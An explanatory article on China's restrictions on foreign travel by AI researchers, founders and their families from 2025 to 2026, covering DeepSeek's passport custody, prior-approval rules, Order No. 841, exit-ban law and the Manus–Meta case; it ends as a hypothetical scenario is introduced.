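# China's travel restrictions on leading AI researchers and founders

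## What was reported in early 2025 and the reasons given

Chinese authorities restrict foreign travel by some founders, executives and employees of the country's leading artificial intelligence companies. The restrictions range from official advice not to visit the United States to formal orders, enforced by border officers, that keep a person in China. The subject became widely known on 28 February 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. Later accounts describe firmer controls, including DeepSeek holding employees' passports and a 2026 rule that requires official consent for some travel. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), published in Fortune, covers these tighter controls.

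DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province on China's east coast. Liang Wenfeng, who had made a fortune with an algorithmic-trading hedge fund, founded it in 2023. Around the turn of 2025, DeepSeek released two language models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American systems on many tests and, by the company's account, cost far less to train. The releases alarmed investors, and on 27 January 2025 the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Both models are open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek put their trained parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, online for anyone to download and run. It also published papers on how it had built the models, but did not publish the training data.

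The Journal's story appeared a month after that market shock. Timsina (2025) summarised it for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Executives at leading companies in AI and other sensitive fields, such as robotics, were to avoid travelling to the United States and its allies "unless absolutely necessary". Those who went had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities on their return what they had done and whom they had met.

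The warning against going was travel advice, with no published rule behind it and no enforcement at the border. The duty to declare a trip was prior reporting, which means that the traveller informs the authorities but does not need their consent. This duty also included a debriefing on return. Nothing reported amounts to a ban, as Nover (2025) stressed in an article for the news site GZERO.

Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued the warnings. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* attributes Zhejiang's inclusion to Alibaba and DeepSeek having their headquarters there. It is unknown whether the central government told these local officials what to say, and "Beijing" can mean either the city or the national government. It is also unclear what would happen to an executive who ignored the advice. A company that needs local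 officials for permits, land and subsidies has good reason to listen to them, so the pressure is probably greater than the lack of a formal penalty suggests.

### One report, many headlines

All of this comes from people the Journal did not name. No ministry, city or province has published an order, so outsiders cannot check its wording, its date or whom it covered. Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office, immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. Chinese officials do not appear to have commented on the advice since.

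On the day the story was published, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the two dozen or so most senior leaders of the Communist Party, to improve national security in areas including AI, according to Reuters, which cited the state broadcaster. This was the closest thing to an official signal, but it was general enough to fit many different policies, and Reuters mentions no remark by Xi about travel.

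Reuters, GZERO, the Asia Business Daily and The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* all credit the Journal and add no sources of their own, so the number of outlets that carried the news doesn't show how well supported it is. Their wording also differs. Reuters describes the authorities as "instructing" people in its opening sentence and "discouraging" them a few lines later, The Decoder uses "advising", and the Asia Business Daily broadens the United States and its allies to "Western countries". Readers can't tell from these verbs how much pressure officials applied.

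Still, officials probably gave such advice. The Journal names the places and describes a reporting procedure, and later accounts of stricter controls support its account, though the exact terms come from the Journal alone.

### Two trips that did not happen

In one of the Journal's two examples, Liang declined an invitation to the AI summit that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France is a US ally, so the absence fits the advice, but it could be explained equally well by the fact that Liang seldom appears in public and had a suddenly famous company to run. Reuters reports the refusal without tying it to any instruction. The Asia Business Daily attributes it to the authorities' directives but mentions no instruction to Liang personally. Less than a week after the summit, Liang attended Xi's symposium for private entrepreneurs in Beijing. This reveals little about why Liang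 skipped Paris, because a Chinese founder can hardly treat an invitation from Xi as optional.

In the other example, the founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a US trip in 2024 after direct instructions from Beijing, according to the Journal's sources. If this is right, the pressure began before R1 made DeepSeek famous and cannot have started as a reaction to DeepSeek's success. The sources did not give the founder's name, the company or the month, so others cannot check the account. A single cancellation also does not show how many other founders received the same instructions and travelled anyway.

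### What a traveller could give away

According to the Journal, the authorities' first worry was that AI experts abroad could divulge confidential information about China's progress. It is not immediately clear what a company like DeepSeek would have left to leak, since it gives its models away and publishes descriptions of its methods.

Published weights and papers leave out much of what a lab's staff know. Nobody can work out from the weights how a model was trained, and papers describe the design that worked. The staff also know which ideas failed, how the team chose and cleaned its data, how engineers kept a training run going when chips broke down, and what they plan to build next. DeepSeek acknowledged part of this gap in its V3 technical report, where it put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.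 A competitor who learned which of those experiments to skip would save money and, more importantly, months of work.

Some of AI labs' secrets can be understood without technical training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported previously non-public details from unnamed insiders. Z.AI, a Chinese lab, had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, the training of a model on answers from a more capable one. Moonshot AI, a rival, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power overseas. A US rule aimed at that access had taken effect on 19 November 2026, a week before the story ran. Moonshot's estimate is more useful to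 an American official judging whether the rule hurts Chinese labs than another paper on model design would be.

So even labs that publish a great deal have something to protect, but travel advice protects it poorly. The Z.AI and Moonshot details reached a reporter, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone had to fly to the United States to pass them on. Researchers can also talk by phone or meet foreigners in China. According to The Decoder, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had said that participants from around the world were welcome at an AI summit there that summer. A trip to California adds long, unsupervised conversations, some of them with people who are hiring, and The Decoder lists the loss of skilled staff to other countries among Beijing's concerns.

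### Technology that leaves by contract

The Decoder also reports that the authorities fear advanced technology could pass to American companies through acquisitions or licensing. The attribution to the authorities is weaker than for the fear of leaks, because Reuters, summarising the same article, mentions only leaks and detention.

A founder might go to the United States to raise money or find customers, and a larger company might offer to buy the start-up, or to license its technology and hire its developers. If the founder accepts, the buyer gets the code and patents, the team moves to the buyer's offices, and China loses a capability without any theft or leak. Open weights change the price of such a deal more than the reason for it. The buyer can already download the model, so it pays for the team and its unpublished know-how.

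A trip can help start such a deal, but the parties can also negotiate by video and sign elsewhere. Advice against visiting the United States would therefore do little more than delay a determined seller. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that Meta agreed to buy at the end of 2025, later became a test case.

### Detention and the Meng Wanzhou case

Chinese authorities also feared that the United States could detain an executive and use that person as a bargaining chip. The Wall Street Journal cited the precedent of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei chief financial officer whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States.

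In December 2018 Canadian authorities arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecommunications company Huawei and a daughter of its founder, on a US warrant (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). American prosecutors accused Meng of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, a country under US sanctions. China arrested two Canadians shortly afterwards, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Donald Trump, then in his first term as president, told Reuters that December that he would intervene in the case if it helped secure a trade deal with China.

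Meng spent almost three years in Vancouver contesting extradition. The fight ended on 24 September 2021, when the US Department of Justice announced in *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution* (2021) that Meng had entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charges and later drop them if the defendant keeps to the terms. According to the South China Morning Post's *No crime and no punishment as Meng Wanzhou admits wrongdoing without guilt*, Meng admitted to untrue statements about the Iranian business without admitting guilt and did not have to keep cooperating with prosecutors. Meng went home, China freed the two Canadians, and the United States dropped its case. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, call this exchange a prisoner swap.

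Chinese officials understandably draw on Meng's case. She was arrested in a country allied with the US, which would explain why the 2025 advice covered allies too, and an American president spoke openly of using her case as leverage. But Meng was a senior officer of a company under criminal investigation, and the charges concerned statements to a bank. Building a good model is not a crime, so an AI researcher is in a comparable position only if prosecutors can allege some other conduct that is.

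American authorities do not appear to have arrested any visiting employee of a Chinese AI lab between the Journal's report and early December 2026. This is only limited reassurance, because questioning at an airport may never reach the news, and there would be no arrests if people followed the advice and stayed at home.

Linwei Ding, the AI engineer whom an American court convicted, was not a visitor to the United States. He worked for Google while secretly working with two companies in China, and a San Francisco jury found him guilty in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that in October the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and MiraclePlus,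 an incubator that had given it seed money in exchange for a stake. Chinese founders and investors may find the sanctions more unsettling than the conviction because they reached the start-up's investor as well, though they applied only to companies and jailed nobody.

There have also been arrests over hardware. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026) concerns the owner of a California technology company, whom prosecutors accuse of sending AI servers to China. People who move chips have more reason to be nervous about such cases than people who train models.

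US border officers encountered a Chinese citizen at Detroit's airport in September 2026, and on 1 December a grand jury charged that person with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the person visited repeatedly to gather information from current and former US officials for Chinese intelligence, using a Beijing think tank as cover. The charges are unproven and do not involve AI, but the case is still relevant to the debriefing rule. If an executive has agreed to tell the Chinese authorities whom they met in America, an American investigator may want to ask about that agreement. It would probably not meet the legal test for a foreign agent, which requires acting under a government's direction or control. But lying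 to a federal agent about it would itself be an offence, so a rule that Chinese officials devised to protect secrets could add to the traveller's risk.

Washington has mostly targeted companies. A Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026, in a case with no human defendants (Sisak and Neumeister). American officials have also discussed investigating Chinese AI companies over distillation and perhaps sanctioning them. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, condemned these plans as based on fabricated grounds. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

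That restraint is only partly reassuring, because a government that postpones a sanction to protect its relations with Beijing is already treating an AI lab as something to bargain with. An ordinary DeepSeek engineer still seems unlikely to be arrested on a visit. Arrest is somewhat more plausible than it was in February 2025, mainly because lab staff would be the obvious witnesses if American investigators looked into the dispute over distillation.

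## How companies and agencies control trips

Travel advice leaves the decision with the traveller, but Chinese employers and agencies have since put some AI staff under two firmer controls. Under passport custody, an employer or agency keeps a person's passport, and the person must ask for it to travel. Under prior approval, the person needs the authorities' consent before leaving. The two are often combined, because the employer or agency can keep the passport until the authorities consent. Both controls were routine in the state sector before they reached AI labs, and much more is publicly known about how they work in the state sector.

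### The older system in the state sector

Since 2003, senior officials and people who handle state secrets have had to report foreign trips in advance. Border officers receive their names and can stop them from leaving without permission, according to Deccan Herald's *No passports, no study abroad*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from August 2025. In practice, the reporting requirement works much like an approval requirement for people on the border list.

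Researchers at leading universities, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies have needed permission to travel for years (*기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?*, in the South Korean newspaper Herald Economy, 2026), and the restrictions have also covered their families. Little is public about how nuclear institutes approve trips. The best descriptions of the approval process come from school and hospital staff who have talked to reporters.

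In these workplaces, the authorities choose whom to restrict by category. According to Firstpost, a primary-school teacher in Sichuan told the Financial Times in 2024 that all teachers and public employees had to hand in their passports and apply to the city's education bureau if they wanted to travel. The arrangement, which officials call "personal travel abroad management", lets local governments decide who may go abroad, how often and where.

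Employees learn of the rule in different ways. One teacher in southern China read in an employment contract that traveling without the school's permission was grounds for dismissal, and later saw the rule repeated in a staff group chat. Some local governments have posted their passport rules online, but many of the people the Times interviewed had heard of them only by word of mouth.

A request may then need several signatures. A nurse in Zhejiang had long wanted to see Vietnam but had never applied to go abroad, which would have required four layers of approval. A music teacher in Hebei applied to visit Malaysia, and the school's principal refused. The nurse would not appear in any count of refusals, although the procedure also kept her at home.

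Some people who get permission to travel must pledge not to endanger national security or speak ill of China while away. Inner Mongolia University of Technology told its staff not to give interviews or meet "outside parties" abroad without authorisation. Travellers who don't hand back their passports within a week of returning can face a five-year travel ban.

Travel controls can continue after an employee leaves the job. According to IBTimes UK's *China Demands Teachers Surrender Passports*, an employee of a state-owned bank in Nanjing handed in her passport when she joined and, after leaving, waited six months for a "de-secrecy process" before she got it back. Some cities make retirees wait two years.

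Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service at City University of Hong Kong, told the Times that many of these restrictions most likely have no clear central mandate. Mid-level officials, themselves under closer scrutiny, were probably avoiding anything that could get them into trouble. That would explain why enforcement was patchy, with nurses at other hospitals in the same Zhejiang city still holding their passports. Landinfo's *Kina* (2025), a briefing from the Norwegian immigration authorities' research unit, says that private employers also take passports and forbid travel under threat of dismissal, and that such bans have become drastically more common in recent years. Nobody outside the Chinese system knows how many people these bans affect.

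### Rare earths, chips and batteries

Specialists in other strategic sectors have secrets they could take abroad, so they are a closer comparison for AI researchers than teachers and nurses, most of whom have none.

China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of missiles and fighter jets. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that China's commerce ministry had asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical specialists, including their expertise, education, research experience and personal details. The Asia Business Daily's *China Tightens Rare Earth Controls... Collecting Even Technicians' Personal Information* says the purpose was to create an official register of experts so that the government could keep track of them. Some experts also had to surrender their passports to their companies or to local authorities. TrendForce's *China’s New Rare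 Earth Rules Reportedly Target Experts, Curb Overseas Travel* suggests that every firm had to collect passports, but the more detailed account says "some" experts, which is the safer reading.

A school collects passports from all its staff. The commerce ministry instead began by finding out who knew what, which is slower but can identify the few people whose departure would do harm.

An executive at a well-known Chinese maker of AI chips told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that company staff with access to secrets, the executive included, had been under travel restrictions for several years, and that even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval. Mainland residents enter Hong Kong on a separate permit, so keeping someone's passport would not by itself prevent that trip. This is a single anonymous interview, but firsthand accounts are rare on this subject. It suggests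 that parts of the chip industry required prior approval for travel well before the first reports of this practice at AI labs.

Battery engineers don't seem to face the same travel controls as AI researchers. No account of them having to hand over their passports or get trips approved in advance appears to have emerged. One likely reason is that Chinese battery makers build factories abroad and have to send engineers to run them, whereas an AI lab can serve foreign customers from Hangzhou. In July 2025, however, China added several battery technologies to its list of restricted exports, so companies need a licence to transfer them abroad. Three of the new entries cover preparing lithium iron phosphate batteries and five cover extracting and processing lithium, according to *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe’s hopes of absorbing battery tech*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank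 on China.

A licence works when a company transfers a defined process under a contract, but it does little to stop an engineer from explaining over dinner why a training run failed. Most of an AI lab's unpublished know-how spreads through conversations like that, so it makes sense that the controls on AI staff look more like those on rare-earth experts.

### DeepSeek and its parent company

The Information, an American technology news site, published the first detailed account of such controls at an AI lab in March 2025. Three people familiar with DeepSeek said that executives had, in the preceding weeks, barred some employees who research and develop its models from travelling abroad freely. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some staff to enforce the limits, according to Firstpost. The aim was to prevent leaks of information that could amount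 to "trade secrets or even state secrets", according to the article as quoted in The Verge's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*.

DeepSeek's managers chose which employees to restrict, and its parent company, High-Flyer, held their passports. An engineer who wanted to travel presumably had to ask the company, but none of these accounts describes how to make a request, who decides it or whether any have been refused. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that DeepSeek has about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, and that the number affected is unclear. With so few employees at DeepSeek, holding even a couple of dozen passports would affect a large part of the research team.

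Other outlets soon gave a different account. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first says that the Chinese government confiscated the passports, and only later names High-Flyer as the company that took them. The Information attributes the travel limits to DeepSeek's executives. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to leave the company, because a government order could still apply after they resign, whereas if the rule is the employer's, they can at least ask for the passport back.

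Officials may still have prompted the executives to act. The Decoder treats the origin of the restrictions as unconfirmed. The mention of state secrets hints at official involvement, since a company can't decide alone what counts as a state secret. But that mention comes from a second-hand quotation, and nobody has described an order to DeepSeek.

The description of DeepSeek as a "national treasure" comes from The Information's reporters, who wrote that sudden fame had earned the start-up "a status akin to national treasure". They were describing how China regards the company. NDTV and Firstpost both wrongly write that Xi's administration gave DeepSeek the label, which is not an official title and carries no legal duties.

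The Information also reported, citing two other people, that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Screening covers a gap left by holding passports, because an investor can fly to Hangzhou and ask the same questions there. It also gives officials early warning of a deal that might move the technology or the team abroad.

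NDTV says the government now helps decide who can invest in DeepSeek. The two sources did not go that far, although an investor who cannot get a meeting is unlikely to invest. It is unknown what the province checks, how often it refuses, or whether video calls also need clearance.

### Prior approval at private AI companies

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun restricting overseas travel by top AI professionals at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models. They need approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad, according to the story, which Bloomberg Law carried as *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Unlike the advice of early 2025, the new requirement applies to overseas travel in general, and officials can refuse permission.

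According to Bloomberg's sources, officials assess people individually and restrict those who do advanced AI work and whom the state considers strategically important. Nusca noted that the group includes founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear how much seniority or role counts. Neither a high rank nor a job at Alibaba seems to be enough. A young researcher who knows how to keep a very large training run stable could be restricted, while the same company's head of marketing could travel freely.

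This selection resembles the rare-earth register more than the blanket collection of teachers' passports. It is harder on the person selected in one respect, because if the duty attaches to their knowledge, changing employers may not remove it. Bloomberg's sources do not appear to have said whether a researcher who resigns stays on the list, or for how long. The Nanjing bank's six-month wait shows that Chinese employers already have a procedure for letting secrets become outdated, but six months may be too short for a lab whose next model takes a year to build.

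The state had a practical reason to extend travel controls to private companies. Much of China's AI elite emerged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and private start-ups, according to a later Bloomberg story quoted in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The older system works through public employers, so it would have covered a computer science professor at a state university but not the professor's former student at DeepSeek.

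Little is publicly known about what happens after someone is selected. The phrase "relevant authorities" could mean a ministry, a provincial office or the police. No form, deadline or right of appeal has become public, nor has any penalty for leaving without consent. It is unclear whether border officers have the list, as they do for senior officials. Above all, nobody has published the number of requests or refusals. Officials may approve nearly everything within days, which would make the system mainly a way of knowing where people are, or they may rarely approve trips to California, which would make it close to a ban on going there.

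Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, Ghosh (2026) reported the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. The story is still plausible because the restrictions it describes would extend a system that already covers state employees and at least one maker of AI chips.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that top engineers at several companies must surrender their passports to their employers. It credits this to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg described a requirement to get approval before travelling. DeepSeek is therefore still the only named AI lab for which there is evidence of passport custody. Alibaba may well hold passports too, but The Next Web's article is weak evidence of this.

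### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered the families of some AI and chip executives whose work officials regard as critical to national security. Their spouses and children must get government approval before going abroad, even for a short trip. The controls also apply to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of companies in strategic fields. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the fullest summary.

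According to the sources, government agencies had recently begun to inform those affected, and two sources said the agencies had already told several people to get approval for their relatives' trips. The agencies therefore seem to notify the executive, who then has to tell the family. It is not known whether the spouse files the request or the executive files for the whole family, or at what age the rule stops applying to children.

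According to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, the controls are meant to keep key staff and their close relatives from becoming a channel for leaks. But children are unlikely to know much technical information, and a more convincing reason is that a researcher whose spouse and children are in China has a strong incentive to come back. 吳 mentions outside speculation that the authorities want to stop whole families from fleeing. That would also explain why the controls cover short trips, since a family planning to leave for good would probably present the trip as a holiday.

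The Chinese state already treats relatives as part of a person's security risk. It has long restricted travel by family members of some people in sensitive state posts, and in Shanghai, applicants to the police can be disqualified if a spouse or close relative has moved abroad. The state has now extended this approach to families whose only connection to it is a relative's job at a private technology company.

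Order No. 841, a regulation allowing exit bans on technology-security grounds, took effect two weeks before Bloomberg's story. 吳 presents it as the legal basis for the wider controls. But neither 黃 nor InternetUA, both summarising Bloomberg's sources, mentions any agency citing the order when it told an executive about the family rule.

Bloomberg could not establish whether the requirement covers the relatives of everyone under restriction. It stressed that the measures are not a general ban on travel by these people and their families. Its sources expected the list to grow but did not say how many people were on it.

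The Sing Tao interview, published two days later, shows that the restrictions were applied unevenly. The chip executive needed approval even to visit Hong Kong, but said the family's travel was so far unaffected and the children could still apply to study abroad.

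## Exit bans in law and in the Manus case

An exit ban is a formal order that border officers enforce. It can stop a traveller even if they have a valid passport and their employer's permission. The main legal basis for exit bans is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013.

Article 12 of the law lists six circumstances in which Chinese citizens may not leave the country. Several are common grounds for exit bans elsewhere, such as an unfinished criminal sentence or a court order to stay in a civil case. Article 12(5) matters most for AI researchers. It covers people who may endanger national security and interests and whom a competent department of the State Council, China's cabinet, has decided to bar from leaving. They need not have broken any rule, and the law sets no maximum length for the ban.

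### A ban and a withheld passport

After deciding on a ban, the department must promptly notify the border inspection authorities, whose officers check every traveller's documents. The law counts a trip to Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan as an exit, so a ban also blocks these trips, which remain possible when an employer keeps only the passport. If the grounds for the ban no longer apply, the department must revoke it and tell the border officers.

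An employer who withholds a passport is not making a decision under this law. The employee still can't travel, because Article 12 also bars anyone without a valid travel document from leaving China, but that bar ends once the passport is returned. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that an authority can impose its own ban even if the employer has approved the travel.

| | Exit ban | Passport custody by a private employer |
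|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Exit and Entry Administration Law, other laws and regulations | Company rules or a contract, if anything |
| Who decides | A State Council department, a court or another authority with legal power to do so | The employer or its parent company |
| At the border | Officers have the decision and refuse exit | Officers refuse exit only because the traveller has no valid document |
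| Notice | Written reasons under Order No. 841, with a secrecy exception | No published procedure at AI labs |
| Remedy | The notice must explain how to seek redress | A request to the employer, or a legal complaint |

China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport illegally. An engineer could in principle invoke it against a private employer, but few people would take legal action against their company to attend a conference.

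The 2013 law gives foreigners a right to administrative review of several measures, including detention and removal from the country, but it specifies no equivalent right for citizens under an exit ban. Order No. 841 partly fills this gap.

### What Order No. 841 added

Premier Li Qiang signed the order, which Xinhua announced on 31 July in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Many of its 19 articles concern false travel documents and the agencies that help people obtain them. In an official question-and-answer text reposted by Zhitongcaijing (2026), the government said that some people had illegally transferred technology after going abroad. It also presented the new grounds for exit bans as an exercise of powers the 2013 law had already granted.

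Article 4 sets out three grounds for exit bans. Immigration authorities may bar people from leaving China for six months to three years after they have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. A citizen who has harmed national security through illegal acts abroad can face a ban of the same length after returning. The commerce ministry or another relevant State Council department may also ban people from leaving if they have broken export-control, technology-trade or similar rules and industrial or technological security may be at risk. The article sets no time limit for this third type of ban.

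The Chinese text, printed beside an English translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), requires both the breach and the danger. Some news coverage missed this. Asia Times joined the two conditions with "or", and the Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), opens by describing a ban on citizens "deemed a potential threat", without mentioning a breach.

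In other respects, the Chinese text is broader than a quick summary suggests. The character 等, roughly "and others", follows both the list of rules and the name of the commerce ministry, so the provision can cover other rules and other departments. The technology ground also does not require a conviction or an earlier penalty, whereas the ground for document fraud applies only after administrative detention. The department that wants the ban can apparently decide for itself that a breach has occurred.

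Such bans have no time limit, but they must still be revoked when their grounds disappear. Because a past breach can't be undone, the department has to judge when the danger has passed, and the order sets no test for that.

Article 6 requires the deciding authority to give the person the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress in writing. The authority may withhold all of this if notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Border officers may pass on only what the deciding authority has told them. The Chinese text does not require notice to come before the restriction, although Song and Guan write that it does. A traveller could therefore learn of a ban at passport control even when the authority intends to give reasons.

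### Two readings of "may endanger"

Song and Guan think the order creates no completely new system of exit approval, and that the authorities may not bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Chinese officials also present the order as limited. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), the National Immigration Administration said the order would not harm ordinary tourism, study or business. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University added that Article 4 requires both a breach and a danger and does not target academic exchanges.

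Critics emphasise how much discretion the authorities have. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government body that handles China policy, said the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis, and was especially worried about Taiwanese who work in technology. A Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times welcomed the discretion, saying that the phrase "may endanger" lets the authorities act before any harm is done. The secrecy exception makes their decisions harder to contest, since people who never see the reasons can hardly show that they broke no rule.

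The narrow reading fits the words of Article 4 better, but it is only partly reassuring because Article 12(5) of the law remains in force and requires no breach. A ministry that cannot identify a broken export rule can still find that a researcher's departure may endanger national security. Working at DeepSeek would not be a sufficient reason under Article 4, but knowledge of an unreleased model might well persuade a ministry under Article 12(5).

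The older power also weakens part of the critics' case. In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, written for the law firm DLA Piper, Zhou (2026) says the order expands the circumstances in which citizens may face a ban. The order does add a named ground, but the phrase "may endanger" had already been in the law for 13 years. Shen's complaint applies better to informal border practices than to bans on security grounds, which already had a legal basis.

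CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 as a clear basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules. This goes further than the text allows. CISTEC's own translation of the technology clause requires a breach, so its description fits Article 12(5) instead.

Much then depends on what counts as a breach. Since 2020, the export catalogue that restricts battery technologies has also covered some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation. It prohibits some other exports outright. Separate rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. They forbid companies to transfer prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders or arranging training. Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), also of Han Kun, connect those rules with Article 4. An engineer's knowledge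 can therefore fall under export control, but only if the technology itself does.

Song and Guan advise companies to check what staff will share abroad, including in conversation, and to keep written records before sensitive trips. They recommend paying particular attention to AI researchers, among others. A cautious company that follows this advice will screen its engineers' travel even though the order doesn't require it, and company lawyers will probably refuse some trips without having heard anything from the government.

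### Which reported controls have support in the order

Article 4 of the order lets a department impose an exit ban after finding a breach. It does not create a list of strategically important researchers or require anyone to seek consent before travelling, so the order does not support the approval system that Bloomberg described for selected AI staff. An agency could use the threat of a ban to make people ask first, but that would be an administrative practice backed by a legal power, not a duty set out in the order.

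The State Secrets Law offers a firmer legal basis for travel restrictions, because it requires people in classified posts to get approval before leaving China. If agencies have classified certain jobs at private labs, the law would apply to the people who hold them. No public account shows that agencies have done this at DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Support for the family rule is even weaker. A partner's job does not bring a spouse under Article 4 if the spouse has broken no export rule. Asia Times describes a closer precedent in the rare earths industry, where authorities in parts of the country had tried requiring relatives of core staff to apply well in advance to go abroad. That scheme began before Order No. 841 took effect.

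The order also provides no basis for a private employer to hold employees' passports. The 2025 travel advice only loosely resembles Article 2, which directs immigration officers to warn travellers about dangerous countries and, where necessary, dissuade them from going. The dangers it names are ones such as war, crime and disease, and do not include leaks of model designs.

### Manus

The Beijing start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. In mid-2025 the company moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore, according to *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* (Nye and Sun, 2026).

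Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for just over $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an inquiry shortly after the announcement, although Meta maintained that the deal complied fully with the law, according to the technology news site Silicon Republic in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The technology had left Beijing before the sale, but Chinese regulators claimed authority over it because engineers had developed the model architecture, training data and know-how in China.

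In March 2026 the authorities summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country during the review. The bans predate Order No. 841, and Nye and Sun, drawing on the Financial Times, place them under the Exit and Entry Administration Law. The government has not published the decisions, so the exact clause is unknown, but Article 12(5) is the most likely one.

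The bans worked only because the founders went back to China from Singapore. An exit ban has no effect on someone who stays abroad. Founders who have moved overseas may now hesitate to answer a summons or visit their parents.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase under the rules for security review of foreign investment and ordered both companies to undo it. Nye and Sun describe this as the first refusal the agency had publicly announced since the review mechanism began in 2011. The agency cited no entry in the export catalogue that covered AI agents, which suggests why the new technology ground might have been awkward to use against Xiao and Ji, since Article 4 would have required the authorities to identify a breach.

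Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete some data users had generated since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Within days the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' bans. Now Finance's summary of that story, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, added that Xiao had told staff of plans to return to Singapore soon. By early September the company was operating under its original founders again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

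Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported on 8 October that the authorities had lifted Xiao's ban and that Manus had raised more than $500 million. It is less clear whether Ji's ban ended at the same time. The plan to lift the bans emerged only in mid-August, so the restrictions apparently lasted more than three months after the April decision. This suggests that the authorities wanted the founders within reach until the separation was complete, not just while officials examined the deal.

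The exit bans did not force Manus back to China. In December Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) described the company as quietly reorganising in Singapore. Beijing seems to have cared more about keeping the technology and team out of American ownership than about where they were located.

Bloomberg's sources said in May that the approval requirement for staff at private labs was not necessarily linked to the Manus case. Officials barred Xiao and Ji because of a particular transaction, while the approval requirement covers people because of what they know, even if they are not planning a deal.

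### One invitation at three dates

A hypothetical engineer trains models at a private lab in Hangzhou and has a US visa. A conference in California invites the engineer to speak about work the lab has already published.

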